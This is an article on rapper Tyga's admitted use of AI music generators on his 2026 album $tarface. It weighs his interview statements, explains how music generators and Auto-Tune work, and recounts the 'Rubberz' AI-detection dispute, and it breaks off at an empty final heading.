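# Tyga's use of AI on his album $tarface

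## What Tyga released and what he has said about it

Tyga is an American rapper, born Michael Nguyen-Stevenson in Compton, California, in 1989. Lil Wayne mentored him from the age of 17, and he broke out on his own with "Rack City" in 2011, according to Apple's short artist biography, *Tyga*. On 31 July 2026 he released his ninth studio album, *$tarface*. It imitates early-1980s pop, and he sings more than he raps on it. Some fans guessed that AI had made parts of the music, and on 6 August Tyga told the music magazine VIBE that it had. He said AI supplied synthesizer parts and guitar solos, but that he did the writing and all the vocals himself.

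### The album and its character

Tyga presents the record as the work of an alter ego, also called $tarface. The name plays on *Scarface*, the 1983 film about a Miami cocaine dealer. XXL's *Tyga Has a New Alter Ego Named $tarface* reported that at the start of July he posted Instagram pictures of the character in leather vests, leopard print and a Jheri curl (a glossy permed hairstyle of the 1980s). The first single, "GAVE U RACKS", was due on 3 July. On 22 July he confirmed a ten-track album. XXL's *Tyga Announces New Album $tarface Based on His 1980s-Inspired Alter Ego* described it as a blend of pop, R&B, funk and synth-wave, a recent style modelled on the synthesizer music of 1980s films. Tyga said he wanted the character to exist apart from his other work "to give me complete freedom creatively".

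The songs loosely follow a story about an antihero who, in Apple's notes on the album, counts hundred-dollar bills and drives too fast on the Miami interstate. Apple describes the music as synths and moody melodies instead of Tyga's usual West Coast rap beats. Some songs use a vocoder, a device that gives a synthesizer tone the shape of a human voice. The singing is less new for Tyga than the costume, because he had already made a sung album, *Kyoto*, in 2018.

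He has also tied the sound to his mother, Pasionaye Nguyen, who was born in 1971 and loved the music of the 1980s. HOT 105's *Tyga embraces a new sound with alter ego on '$TARFACE'* quotes him telling the magazine People, "This was her era." She died on 18 January 2025, according to his tribute, which HotNewHipHop's *Tyga Pens Heartbreaking Tribute To His Mother A Month After Her Passing* reprinted.

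HOT 105 credits the release to Last Kings Music and Empire, a San Francisco label. Gazetteer SF notes that Empire's roster also includes Fenix Flexin, the Los Angeles rapper behind "Rubberz", a synth-pop hit from the same summer that drew the same suspicions about AI. Tyga and Fenix Flexin recorded "Lavi$h" together and previewed it on Instagram in early June. XXL counted more than 13 million views within two weeks and still listed the song as part of the album on 22 July.

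"Lavi$h" did not make the album. Ratings Game Music's release-day review, *$TARFACE & Tyga* (2026), lists ten songs: "Spinning in Circles", "White Grains", "Powdered Dreams", "Just Us Tonight", "Freezing", "Gave U Racks", "Time Is Currency", "Affection", "Died 4U" and "Last Forever". Tyga told VIBE that "Lavi$h" did not fit the album's aesthetic. Galiher (2026) recalled in *Tyga Says He Used AI in the Making of His New ‘$tarface’* that the song first made people wonder whether he was using AI. That may have been part of the reason he left it off, but nothing Tyga has said suggests so.

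### Generated parts and generated songs

Much of the argument over *$tarface* is about what "using AI" means, and the phrase covers very different ways of working. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, images or sound. A music generator, such as the well-known Suno, is a generative AI program that produces finished audio from a text description, lyrics or a sample recording. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) describes the producer Timbaland demonstrating Suno on TikTok by feeding in a beat that another producer had made.

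A song is fully generated when a music generator produces both its music and its singing. It is AI-assisted when people made it but used generated material for some parts, such as a synth line or a solo. As an example of AI assistance, the rapper K Camp told VICE that he would record a whole song himself, then put it into Suno and ask for background melodies. The same program can do both, so even if Tyga had named the one he used, the name alone would not show how much of the album it generated.

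Tyga claims that AI generated some of the synth and guitar parts on *$tarface* and that all the vocals are recordings of him. That would make the album AI-assisted.

### The People interview: "old hardware"

According to *Tyga Admits AI Use on $TARFACE After Earlier Denial* (Hayes, 2026), a short article on a minor news site, Tyga spoke to People about a week before he spoke to VIBE, so the People interview took place around the day the album came out.

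Tyga told People that he and his team used a lot of old hardware, even for the mixing. He mentioned delays, which repeat a sound, and harmonizers, which double it at another pitch, and said, "Everything that we used was stuff that they used in the '80s." These remarks come from the same article, so their wording should be treated with a little caution.

Taken literally, the remark about hardware rules out AI, since AI music generators weren't available in the 1980s. It also fits Tyga's promotion of the album earlier in July, when he said he wanted neither modern drums nor modern mixing. But Hayes does not quote him being asked or answering a question about AI, and the headline's "denial" is an inference from the hardware remark. Tyga may have meant only the effects units, not every sound on the album, since the sentence comes straight after a comment about mixing. Most readers would still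 have thought that the synths were old machines played by a person.

Alex Suskind, news director of Pitchfork, gave a stronger version of the story in an NPR interview that appears in Interlochen Public Radio's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026). He said that people had accused Tyga of using AI and that Tyga had firmly told them he had not, but he gave no quotation, date or outlet. His account seems to conflict with Tyga's statement to VIBE that "I've never spoken on this with anybody", though that statement could be false, or "this" could mean his working methods in general. Suskind may also have been thinking of Fenix Flexin, who did deny that AI had made "Rubberz", according to Complex's *Tyga Admits to Using AI on New Album*, and posted a video file to show how the song was produced. The two are easy to confuse because both are Empire rappers suspected of using AI on similar-sounding records,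 and The Fader's *Tyga and Fenix Flexin are not beating the AI allegations* (2026) named both in its headline.

The People interview therefore supports an implied denial, through one secondary source. An explicit one remains hearsay.

Suskind also got the order of events wrong when he said, with an "I believe", that the VIBE interview came just before the album. AfroTech dates the album to 31 July and the interview to 6 August, and Galiher, writing on 7 August, also puts the confirmation after the release. The order matters because listeners could have known about the AI on the album's first day if Tyga had told VIBE before the release. Instead, for six days his most specific public comment on how he made the record was the one about 1980s equipment.

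### The VIBE interview: "For sure"

Galiher reports that VIBE's interviewer, Mikey Fresh, asked Tyga "point blank" whether he had used any AI music programs. According to Hayes, Tyga answered, "For sure."

Tyga then said he had kept quiet because talking about how he makes music was like a magician explaining his tricks, and listeners would either like the songs or not. He added, "we definitely used AI as a [tool]". He expected people to be angry with him for saying so, compared AI to Auto-Tune, and said it was where technology was going.

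When asked where he had used AI on the album, Tyga described needing "some '80s synths for a certain part of this song" and wanting "a guitar solo done ASAP". The music site mxdwn has the fullest version of his answer. Complex notes that he did not say which songs he meant. But he said that "as far as the writing, all the vocals are all me."

mxdwn misreported that last sentence. According to its report, Tyga said the production and vocals were free of AI, but he said "writing", not "production". The difference matters because production in hip-hop and pop covers the instrumental track, which is where he had just said AI was used. A reader relying on mxdwn's summary would think he had contradicted himself within a minute or claimed far more than he did.

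Reports also disagree about whether he named a program. The newsletter writer Diep writes in *$tarface Got Me Through a Long Road Trip* that Tyga admitted using "AI and Suno" to get the synths and the solo. FODMAP Everyday, a site known mainly for diet recipes, also reports that he confirmed using "programs including Suno". Gazetteer SF writes that he did not specify which services he used.

No quote from Tyga published by these outlets, or by Galiher, mxdwn, Complex or AfroTech, includes the word "Suno". The simplest way to reconcile the reports is that the interviewer mentioned Suno as an example when he asked about AI music programs, and Tyga's "For sure" answered the whole question. It would then be fair for Diep and FODMAP Everyday to say that he had confirmed using Suno, and for Gazetteer SF to say that he had specified nothing. This is a guess, though it fits all the published reports.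 Even if it is right, his answer is weak evidence about which program made the sounds on the album, because it would not rule out other programs and he might not have meant it as an answer about Suno at all.

Tyga pointed to his 15 years of hits when he spoke to VIBE, and said of the album, "we still created everything as a whole". He named musicians he had been listening to, including Prince, Hall & Oates, Michael Jackson, Rick James, The Police and Tom Petty. He also spoke of $tarface in the third person, as an artist who could do whatever he liked.

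### The TMZ interview: "only"

A week later, on Thursday 13 August, Tyga appeared on the celebrity news show *TMZ Live* to defend himself after Pitchfork gave the album 0.0 out of 10 and the singer Doja Cat mocked it. He arrived in 1980s clothes with a lit cigarette. On 14 August, 99JAMZ's *Tyga clarifies AI use on '$tarface' album* (2026) described him as speaking in the persona of $tarface.

TMZ's *Tyga Defends '$TARFACE' After Pitchfork's 0/10 Rating, Responds to Doja Cat Diss* (2026) reports that Tyga said he used AI only for some synths and guitar solos, spent three months in the studio, wrote every song and performed every vocal. He blamed the confusion on young people who had not read his original comments. He called the album an experiment, said he had not decided whether to use AI again, and acknowledged that the controversy had brought him plenty of publicity.

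This differs slightly from what he told VIBE. There he gave a synth part and a guitar solo in a hurry as examples, which left room for other uses. TMZ reported that he used AI only for those purposes, and mentioned several guitar solos instead of one. "Only" is TMZ's paraphrase and may be stricter than what he said on air. But he had more reason to set a limit on 13 August than on 6 August, because people had started calling *$tarface* an AI album in between.

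In the two interviews, Tyga has not specified how much he used AI. "Some synths" could mean eight bars in one chorus or the main riff of every track, and on a synth-pop record the synths are most of what a listener hears apart from the voice. He has not mentioned the drums or the bass, though "only" implies that they were not AI-generated. He also has not said whether the album includes the generated audio itself or whether musicians used it as a sketch and replayed it. The three months in the studio are evidence of effort but only weak evidence of how much AI was used, since a team could spend that long playing synthesizers or choosing, editing and singing over generated tracks.

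### How far his word goes

Tyga's admission to VIBE establishes that generative AI contributed to *$tarface* about as well as an artist's word can. An old idea in the law of evidence holds that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true, and his admission fits it fairly well. He had promoted the album on its period authenticity, he knew that many listeners dislike AI in music, and he said outright that the admission would make people mad. He has conceded that the controversy got him attention, but a false confession would have been an odd way to seek it, since it meant giving up his story about old hardware and any producer or engineer on the sessions could have contradicted him.

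The same reasoning doesn't support the rest of his account, because saying that he wrote and sang everything protects the part of the work that matters most to a vocalist's reputation. The claim may well be true, but making it in the same interview as an admission doesn't make it more credible. Neither does repeating it to TMZ, since both statements come from him.

Tyga's knowledge also varies from claim to claim. He knows whether he sang "Affection" himself, but he may know much less about where each instrumental sound came from. According to Complex, he said that his production team used the AI, and in the quotations he nearly always says "we". A producer could have generated a bass line or a drum fill without mentioning it, so Tyga's list could be sincere but incomplete.

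If Hayes quotes People accurately, Tyga said that everything he used came from the 1980s, then said a week later that AI had supplied some of the synths. In that case he was either careless or misleading, and his similarly sweeping claim that "all the vocals are all me" needs evidence beyond his own word.

Tyga's statement about the writing is also unclear, because "writing" can mean the lyrics alone or the lyrics, melody and chords. The distinction hardly mattered when a rapper wrote words to a producer's beat, but a music generator given lyrics returns them sung to a tune. Someone could write all the lyrics, let the program compose the melody, re-record the generated vocals in their own voice, and truthfully say that the words and all the vocals were theirs. Nothing shows that Tyga worked this way, and if he meant the melodies too, he has denied it. In the published quotations, nobody asks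 him which he meant.

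## How AI makes a synth part, and whether that is like Auto-Tune

Tyga gave two examples of using AI, which were getting '80s synths for part of a song and getting a guitar solo in a hurry. A music generator can do either in seconds. Complex quotes him defending AI as "no different than when Auto-Tune came out". Whether that comparison holds depends largely on the inputs and outputs of each kind of program.

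The companies behind Suno and Udio, two of the best-known music generators, have explained little about how their programs work. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that both launched without technical reports. Other developers have published detailed designs, which tend to share the same steps. The software compresses recordings into short codes, and developers train a neural network on these codes paired with descriptions of the recordings. Given a new description, the network produces new codes to match it, and a decoder turns them into sound. Suno and Udio probably work in much the same way, though nobody outside the companies can check.

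### From a prompt to a waveform

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. A CD-quality stereo recording holds 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each of its two channels, so a 16-second passage takes about 1.4 million numbers. A program that produced them one at a time would be very slow and would have to keep a chord sequence consistent across hundreds of thousands of steps, so nearly all current generators work on a compressed version of the audio.

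An encoder network compresses audio into codes, and a decoder network turns the codes back into audio. Developers train the pair on real recordings until the rebuilt copy sounds close to the original. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that replaces every 4,096 measurements per channel with one code of 256 numbers. At about 10.76 codes a second, the 16-second passage becomes roughly 172 codes, which contain 1/32 as many numbers as the original audio. The training also favours codes from which a very simple calculation can recover the notes that are sounding, so the codes carry musical information in a form the next network can use.

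That next network is trained on recordings paired with text. Stable Audio 3's larger versions trained on 806,284 licensed recordings from the music library AudioSparx, plus several hundred thousand Creative Commons recordings from the sound archive Freesound. The AudioSparx files came with text such as titles, genres, moods, instruments and tempo in beats per minute (BPM). For each training example, the software combined a random selection of these into a prompt like "Instruments: Guitar, Drums, Bass Guitar, Moods: Uplifting". Nobody programmed in rules about harmony or a definition of a synthesizer. After enough examples, the word "synthesizer" in a prompt pushes the output towards the kinds of codes that synthesizer recordings produce.

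The training task is to undo noise. Stable Audio 3 uses a method called flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. The software takes the codes of a real recording, x₀, and mixes them with random noise, ε:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise goes in. At t = 0 the mixture xₜ is the clean recording, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The difference ε − x₀ gives the direction from the recording to the noise. The network has to estimate that direction from the mixture alone, and training adjusts it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

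L(θ) = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

- L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's estimates are.
- θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, of which the medium-sized version has 1.4 billion.
- v(xₜ, t, c; θ) is the network's estimate of the direction, given the noisy mixture xₜ, the noise level t and the conditions c, which include the text prompt and the length of the piece.
- ε − x₀ is the correct answer, which the software knows because it added the noise itself.
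- The double bars with the small 2 mean that the software squares the error in each number and adds the squares up.
- E means the average over many recordings, many batches of noise and many values of t.

For example, if the code is a single number, 0.8, and the noise is −0.4, then halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct direction is −1.2. If the network predicts −1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and the software changes the weights slightly to reduce it. With the correct direction, the network can recover the recording's code, because 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

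To make new music, the program starts with a prompt and pure noise, which contains no recording to recover. It changes the noise in small steps, using the network to compute a new direction at each one, until it has codes that resemble those of recordings with similar descriptions. The decoder then turns these codes into a waveform. The basic version of Stable Audio 3 needs 50 to 100 steps. Further training, in which a second network scores the results against real recordings, reduces that to eight. The medium version makes a piece of up to 6 minutes 20 seconds in 1.31 seconds on a data-centre chip. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different riff each time.

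The other main method treats music more like text. MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, describes each fiftieth of a second with four tokens, each an entry from a table of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the sound and the other three correct it. A network trained on token sequences from real music assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process. Modrzejewski and colleagues count 200 tokens per second of music, which makes 3,200 for the 16-second passage. MusicGen staggers the four streams of tokens so that it can predict one token from each at the same time, which reduces the work to 803 steps.

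Several 2026 systems combine the two methods. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that generates tokens setting out the sections and arrangement, and a diffusion network that then fills in the acoustic detail. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar two-step process. Qwen-Music also generates a vocal melody as tokens before it produces any audio, so it composes a tune in a fairly literal sense.

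### What Treblo has published

The maker of Treblo, a music generator called Sonauto until June 2026, says its own AI detector points to AI in most of *$tarface*. The company has published very little about how Treblo works. Sonauto's *Meet Melodia v3 for Developers*, a sales page for version 3 of its model, attributes the model's low running costs to a "language model architecture", which suggests that it predicts tokens in order, like MusicGen. The promise that a song starts playing after about 15 seconds, while the rest is still being generated, suggests the same, since a program that generates a song in order finishes the opening first.

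A column on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026), instead describes Melodia as a diffusion model that works on a whole song at once. The column may be describing an earlier version, or the current model may be a hybrid, so both accounts could be partly right. The company's own wording is better evidence about version 3, but it is only three words on a marketing page.

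Sonauto's page does not describe the codes, the size of the network or the recordings it trained on. *Treblo kan Taylor Swift nadoen* (Hans, 2026), an article on a Dutch music site, reports that Treblo won't disclose its training music and that its founder, Ryan Tremblay, said in January that the company probably used the same songs as its competitors.

The page lists style tags that users can choose from, including "early 1980s", "synthpop", "synthesizer" and "electric guitar". These would cover most of what Tyga told VIBE he needed, but the list also covers nearly every other genre, so it isn't evidence that he used Treblo.

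### Eight bars of synth, as an illustration

Nobody has published session files from *$tarface* or a step-by-step account of how the team worked, so the following example is invented, though the tools in it are real.

A producer has a recording of a sung verse in A minor at 120 BPM. The verse has eight bars of four beats and lasts 16 seconds, with two bars each of A minor, F, C and G. She wants a bright synth riff behind the voice, like one a 1982 single might have.

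The quickest way to make a synth part with AI is to type a description such as "1980s synth-pop, analog synthesizer riff, bright, 120 BPM, A minor, instrumental, no drums". The descriptions that Evans and colleagues list for their training music include tempo, genre, mood and instruments, but no chords, so a program trained this way has little basis for moving the harmony to F in the third bar when the song does. The riff may be good but clash with the singer.

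She can get closer by uploading the verse. A Udio help page shows paying users how to upload a recording and then extend it, remix it or replace a section. Researchers have also built programs for almost the same problem. SingSong, from 2023, generates an accompaniment to a given vocal. Diff-A-Riff, from 2024, generates one instrumental track to fit the rest of a mix, and according to Modrzejewski and colleagues it can make 95 seconds of audio in eight seconds. With programs like these, the uploaded music supplies the harmony and tempo.

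The AI returns audio, so she can't open it and move a wrong note as she could with a score. She gets a handful of versions with different tunes, throws most of them away and asks for more. 凤凰网 reports that Treblo puts no limit on free use, so she can ask for as many as she likes. She might keep the first four bars of one and the last four of another.

If the program has added drums and bass anyway, she needs the synth on its own track, which engineers call a stem. Stem separators, programs that split a finished recording into approximate stems, usually leave traces of the drums in the synth stem. 凤凰网 reports that in June 2026 Suno changed its stem tool so that AI generates each part from scratch. This removes the traces, but the new part doesn't always match the original mix.

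Then she edits the riff. If it came back at 121 BPM instead of 120, eight bars would end 0.13 seconds early, about the length of a sixteenth note, and the last bar would sound rushed. Stretching the riff by less than one per cent fixes the timing. If it is slightly flat against the voice, she shifts its pitch up. For a guitar solo played one note at a time, she could do this with Auto-Tune.

If only the sixth bar is wrong, she can mark it and have the program replace only that bar, a technique called inpainting. To train Stable Audio 3 for this, the software hid random segments in a tenth of the examples and everything after a random point in another tenth, so the network had to fill the gap using the music that remained. 凤凰网 describes the same feature in Treblo, where the new passage follows the tempo, key and rhythm of the surrounding music. Finally, she sets the level, cuts the frequencies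 that interfere with the voice and adds some echo.

By this point she has decided that the verse needs a riff, what period it should evoke, which version is best, where to cut it and how loud to play it. The program supplied the notes, the rhythm and the tone. Choosing one riff out of twenty is a musical judgement, the same one producers make when they pick from a session guitarist's takes, but she didn't compose the riff.

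An artist who uses AI to generate a guitar solo leaves more to the program than one who generates a synth line. Many '80s synth parts came from a sequencer, a device that repeats programmed notes with machine timing, so they involved little playing. Most of the interest of a guitar solo is in the playing, such as how far the guitarist bends a string or how late a phrase comes in. A program that generates the solo supplies all of that along with the tune.

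### Generating the whole song and singing over it

The same producer could start with only lyrics. She pastes them into a song generator, adds "1980s synth-pop, male vocalist", and gets back a complete song with a voice singing the lyrics. She then removes the voice with a stem separator. A singer learns the generated melody and records it, and she mixes his vocal over the generated backing.

The program generated the tune, chords, bass line, drums and order of the sections in the finished track, except for anything she changed afterwards. Listeners might well struggle to tell this record from the one with the eight-bar riff.

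The two cases differ in what remains when the generated material is removed. In the eight-bar case, the producer can mute the synth and still have her song, a little emptier, because it existed before she opened the program. In the other case, muting the generated tracks leaves a man singing a melody that the program wrote. By Tyga's account, *$tarface* is much nearer the eight-bar case. Many uses fall between the two, such as generating a full backing track for a melody the team wrote itself, or keeping a generated chorus and writing new verses around it.

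### How Auto-Tune works

Auto-Tune corrects the pitch of a recorded voice. The American audio company Antares released it in 1997. Its inventor, Andy Hildebrand, had processed seismic data for the oil industry, and he applied related mathematics to singing.

The program first works out what note the singer is on. A held note is a wave that repeats almost exactly, hundreds of times a second. The program compares the recording with a delayed copy of itself and looks for the shortest delay at which the two line up, which is the length of one cycle. If a cycle lasts about 102.6 measurements, at 44,100 measurements a second, the voice is at 430 hertz (cycles a second).

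Next, the software targets the nearest note in the key or scale the user has set. Here that is the A at 440 hertz, so the singer is flat by about two-fifths of a semitone (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys). An engineer can also draw the target notes by hand.

Finally, the software shifts the voice. To raise the pitch from 430 to 440 hertz, it shortens each cycle to about 100.2 measurements. This would also shorten the phrase, so the software occasionally repeats a cycle to keep the timing. The retune speed setting controls how quickly the voice moves to the target pitch. A slow setting preserves the singer's slides and wobbles, and most listeners don't notice the correction. At the fastest setting, the voice jumps from note to note, which produces the robotic effect on Cher's "Believe" (1998).

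All of this is a calculation on one person's voice. It doesn't need a collection of other singers' records to work from.

| | Auto-Tune | A generated synth part | A generated song that a person re-sings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A recorded voice and a key | A text prompt, sometimes with the existing song | Lyrics and a text prompt |
| What comes out | The same performance at adjusted pitches | A new instrumental recording | A complete song, whose vocal a singer then replaces |
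| Who chose the notes | The singer or songwriter, with the software rounding to the nearest one | The program, with a person picking among the results | The program, except where a person changed the tune |

The note-choosing row oversimplifies Auto-Tune, because heavy use can replace a melody entirely. In 2009 the Gregory Brothers, an American group, began posting "Auto-Tune the News", a series of videos in which newsreaders and politicians appeared to sing. The Gregory Brothers, not the newsreaders, chose the notes, so the tunes still came from people.

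### What the history supports

Tyga's comparison was partly about how people react to new tools. He told VIBE that some people opposed Auto-Tune, "but real artists took it and used it," which is roughly what happened.

The makers of "Believe" were at first reluctant to say how they made the effect. In February 1999 the producer Mark Taylor told the magazine *Sound on Sound* that it came from a vocoder pedal. His explanation closely resembles the remarks about old hardware that Tyga reportedly made to *People*. The backlash against Auto-Tune peaked about ten years later. Members of the rock band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to the 2009 Grammy awards in protest, Jay-Z released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)" that June, and in 2010 *Time* put the program on a list of the 50 worst inventions. By then Kanye West, now known as Ye, had already sung an entire album through it, *808s & Heartbreak*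 (2008). Within a few years rappers such as Future and Travis Scott had made it a normal part of rap.

Synthesizers and drum machines had met similar resistance. Queen put notes on several album sleeves in the 1970s saying they had used no synthesizers, then used one on *The Game* in 1980. In 1982 the central London branch of Britain's Musicians' Union voted for a ban on synthesizers and drum machines because it worried they would replace orchestral players, but the union as a whole never imposed one.

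Two of the acts Tyga named as influences used drum machines on hits in the early 1980s. Hall & Oates built "I Can't Go for That" (1981) on a preset pattern from a Roland drum machine, and Prince programmed the drums of "When Doves Cry" (1984) on a Linn LM-1. The pop that *$tarface* imitates gets much of its sound from devices that some musicians at the time wanted to keep out.

So early hostility from musicians doesn't reliably predict what they will think in twenty years, and Tyga can fairly point that out. But the examples are biased, since people remember the technologies that caught on. They also don't show that the objections were mistaken. Drum machines did take work from drummers, even though listeners got used to the sound. Tyga's other defence, that AI is where technology is going, has the same problem. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that people should accept AI just because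 they eventually will.

Sampling, the reuse of pieces of existing recordings, is the awkward case for him. Hip-hop producers sampled freely in the 1980s. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for sampling a Gilbert O'Sullivan song, and opened the ruling with "Thou shalt not steal". Sampling survived, and almost nobody now doubts that it is a creative practice, but its critics largely won the argument about ownership, and labels began to insist on permission and payment. If generated music follows that precedent, it could become ordinary and still leave people like Tyga's producers with new obligations.

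### A microphone with nobody at it

The comparison to Auto-Tune is much weaker as a description of what the tools do. Auto-Tune needs someone's singing to correct, while a generator can produce a complete guitar solo without anyone playing a guitar. Tyga's own example is a guitar solo, which Auto-Tune couldn't have given him.

Ye made the same comparison a year earlier, with somewhat better grounds. The A.V. Club's *Kanye West claims forthcoming album will feature "NO AI"* describes a 2025 interview in which he said he used AI "the same way I incorporated Auto-Tune" and called it a tool, "not a replacement". He said he sent songs and samples to his engineer with the instruction "AI". Viewers noticed that the accompanying video showed him using Audimee, a service that changes the character of a voice. That kind of voice conversion keeps the melody and timing of a performance, so it is fairly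 similar to Auto-Tune, unlike making a solo from a prompt. Ye later announced that his album *Bully* would contain no AI, which suggests that even someone who had praised the technology saw an advantage in avoiding it.

Unlike Auto-Tune, generators also depend on other people's recordings. A program can produce a convincing '80s solo only because it trained on recordings of guitarists, or on something derived from them. How much this should count against it depends on the program. Stable Audio 3 trained on licensed and Creative Commons recordings, so the rights holders had at least agreed to some form of reuse, although a guitarist who sold a track to a music library years ago may not have expected it to be used to train AI.

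Less is known about what music the better-known programs were trained on. Modrzejewski and colleagues write that training collections are mostly undisclosed. Hans reports that the newsletter Zinstrel asked Treblo for a song in the style of Taylor Swift in September and again in early November 2026, and got a convincing imitation both times. Treblo's training music probably included Swift's records or very close copies of her style.

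Suno's v6 models, released in September 2026, are the first the company trained with help from record labels, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) lists Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe as the partners. The models came out too late for *$tarface*, so if Tyga's team used Suno, it used a model from before those partnerships. Nobody can properly weigh the objection for his album until Tyga names the program.

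### Samples, loops and hired guitarists

A defender of Tyga has a good reply to the point about performance, which is that AI is better compared to samples and preset loops than to Auto-Tune. For decades, pop and hip-hop artists have used notes they didn't play. A sample is somebody else's performance. A preset loop is a short passage that a software company sells for anyone to use, and Usher's "Love in This Club" (2008), a US number one, takes its main synth riff from stock loops that Apple supplied with its music software. Rappers in particular seldom choose the notes behind them. DJ Mustard produced "Rack City", and nobody thinks less of Tyga for not playing the keyboard on it.

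The eight-bar riff seems to replace a loop or a session player, not any of Tyga's own part in the record, since he would have been singing over somebody else's synth line anyway. If AI supplied only what he says it did, that answers most of the complaint that he didn't make the music himself.

A generated riff still differs from a sample, whose player a listener can look up and the artist can credit, and from a loop, whose maker sold it for this purpose. It draws on an unknown number of players, and none of them can point to the bar that came from their record. It can also fit the song's key, tempo and chords, and another record is unlikely to have the same riff, so it is more useful to a producer than a loop and a more direct substitute for a musician. The comparison with loops can't settle the legal questions of who owns such a part and who deserves a credit for it.

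The loop comparison also gets weaker as AI generates more of the song. It works for a riff or a solo. If a program supplied the whole backing track, it would be closest to a hired producer and band, and if it supplied the melodies too, it would be closest to an uncredited songwriter. Auto-Tune resembles none of these, since even at its most extreme setting it needs a person to sing first. Tyga would have had a stronger case if he had compared AI to a stock loop or a session guitarist, but he would then have been admitting that the part wasn't his.

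## What audio analysis shows about "Rubberz" and $tarface

Tyga has never said how much of *$tarface* was made with AI, but AI programs can leave traces in a recording. The best-documented search for such traces that summer was on "Rubberz", a synth-pop song by his labelmate Fenix Flexin that reached number 58 on the *Billboard* Hot 100, the main US singles chart. Fenix denied using AI on the song, then admitted using some after a producer and a software company published evidence of it. His admission makes "Rubberz" a partial test of their methods. The software company later ran the same detector on Tyga's album.

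### "Rubberz", from denial to admission

Fenix Flexin, a member of the Los Angeles rap crew Shoreline Mafia, sings in a British accent on "Rubberz", and listeners suspected AI as soon as he posted snippets. When the interviewer Shaka Wear asked him about it on 2 June, he didn't say whether the song used AI. According to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026), he said he understood the suspicion because the music was so far from what people expected of him, and explained that he had grown up with his father playing it.

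The denials came after the release on 5 June. XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI* describes commenters under a video of Fenix Flexin performing the song who refused to believe that the voice was his. He answered "No sirrrrrrr" and, according to The Daily Wire, added that he had recorded it the same way as all his music. The podcaster Bootleg Kev also said Fenix had told him the song wasn't AI-generated. These denials are weak evidence, because an artist with a hit had good reason to make them whether or not they were true.

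Fenix gave a better answer by singing the song in public. AllHipHop's *Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For “Rubberz” Hit?* describes a video in which he performs parts of it without any backing. The writer wasn't impressed by the singing but found it a compelling argument. The video shows that Fenix can produce something like the voice on the record. But he could have learned a generated melody as easily as one of his own, so it can't show who wrote the tune or whose voice was recorded.

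In late July the hip-hop producer Medasin posted a video claiming that "Rubberz" came from Treblo, an obscure music generator. His best evidence was the song's file name. *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?* (Catlin, 2026) reports that it contained the word "Sonauto", which was Treblo's name until two days before "Rubberz" came out. This strongly suggests that someone had been using the generator, but it doesn't show how much of that file ended up in the finished song.

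Medasin also used Treblo to imitate the record. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) says he easily reproduced the vocal style and got lyrics that reused several motifs from "Rubberz". The vocal imitation proves only that Treblo can make such a voice. The lyrics are stronger evidence, because a shared taste for the 1980s is less likely to explain shared phrases. Still, Medasin chose which results to show, and any two songs about a rapper's life will overlap somewhat. He could have made a better case by generating 50 songs, counting how many contained each motif, and doing the same with a different generator. The Daily Wire, relaying an interview he gave to WIRED, quotes him calling it "a mathematical impossibility" that Fenix hadn't used Treblo, but the file name and the imitations don't support so strong a claim.

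Fenix responded by posting the song's stems. Medasin replied that a stem separator can split any finished track into vocals, instruments, bass and drums, and that Fenix had done this to a Treblo song and layered his own voice over it. Fenix then deleted the post. Medasin was right that anyone can make these four stems from an MP3, so they prove very little. A full session file, with separate takes and edits, would have been much stronger evidence. The deletion looks bad, but Fenix may have deleted the post because people were mocking it. Medasin also claimed that the song was "fully" AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with his theory that Fenix added his own voice.

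On Monday 3 August Treblo released its detector, the Treblo AI Music Classifier. Stereogum uploaded the "Rubberz" MP3 from SoundCloud and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The Verge's *Sure seems like Fenix Flexin used AI music generator Treblo* adds that the result came with "high confidence", and that the tool recognises only Treblo's output. Unlike the file name, this evidence came from the released song's audio. It suggests that the recording contains Treblo audio but doesn't identify which part.

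Treblo's co-founder and chief executive, Ryan Tremblay, said in a statement that "someone appears to have used our model". Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce* paraphrases him as saying that the track was likely generated entirely with Treblo, but the words it quotes would also be true if someone had generated only the backing with the model.

On 7 August, Fenix admitted in an Instagram reply to a fan, "Never said I didn't use AI" (Catlin, 2026, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*). He wrote that he had only said AI had nothing to do with "the recording process", and added, "I didn't even know what da app was till we mixed it". He called AI a tool, as Tyga had the day before.

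The June comment did cover how he recorded the song, so his distinction between using AI and recording with it isn't entirely an afterthought. But the distinction doesn't fit what Bootleg Kev said Fenix had told him. The remark about the app suggests that someone else on the team ran the program.

The Fader went further than his words when it reported that he had admitted making the song with Treblo, and that it was the first fully AI-generated song on the Hot 100. His quoted reply didn't name Treblo, and he still maintained that the recording was his. The file name, the detector result and his admission make it very likely that "Rubberz" contains Treblo audio. It is still unclear whether that audio includes the lead voice, and Medasin's imitations are a reason to doubt Fenix's account of it.

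### Treblo's results for $tarface

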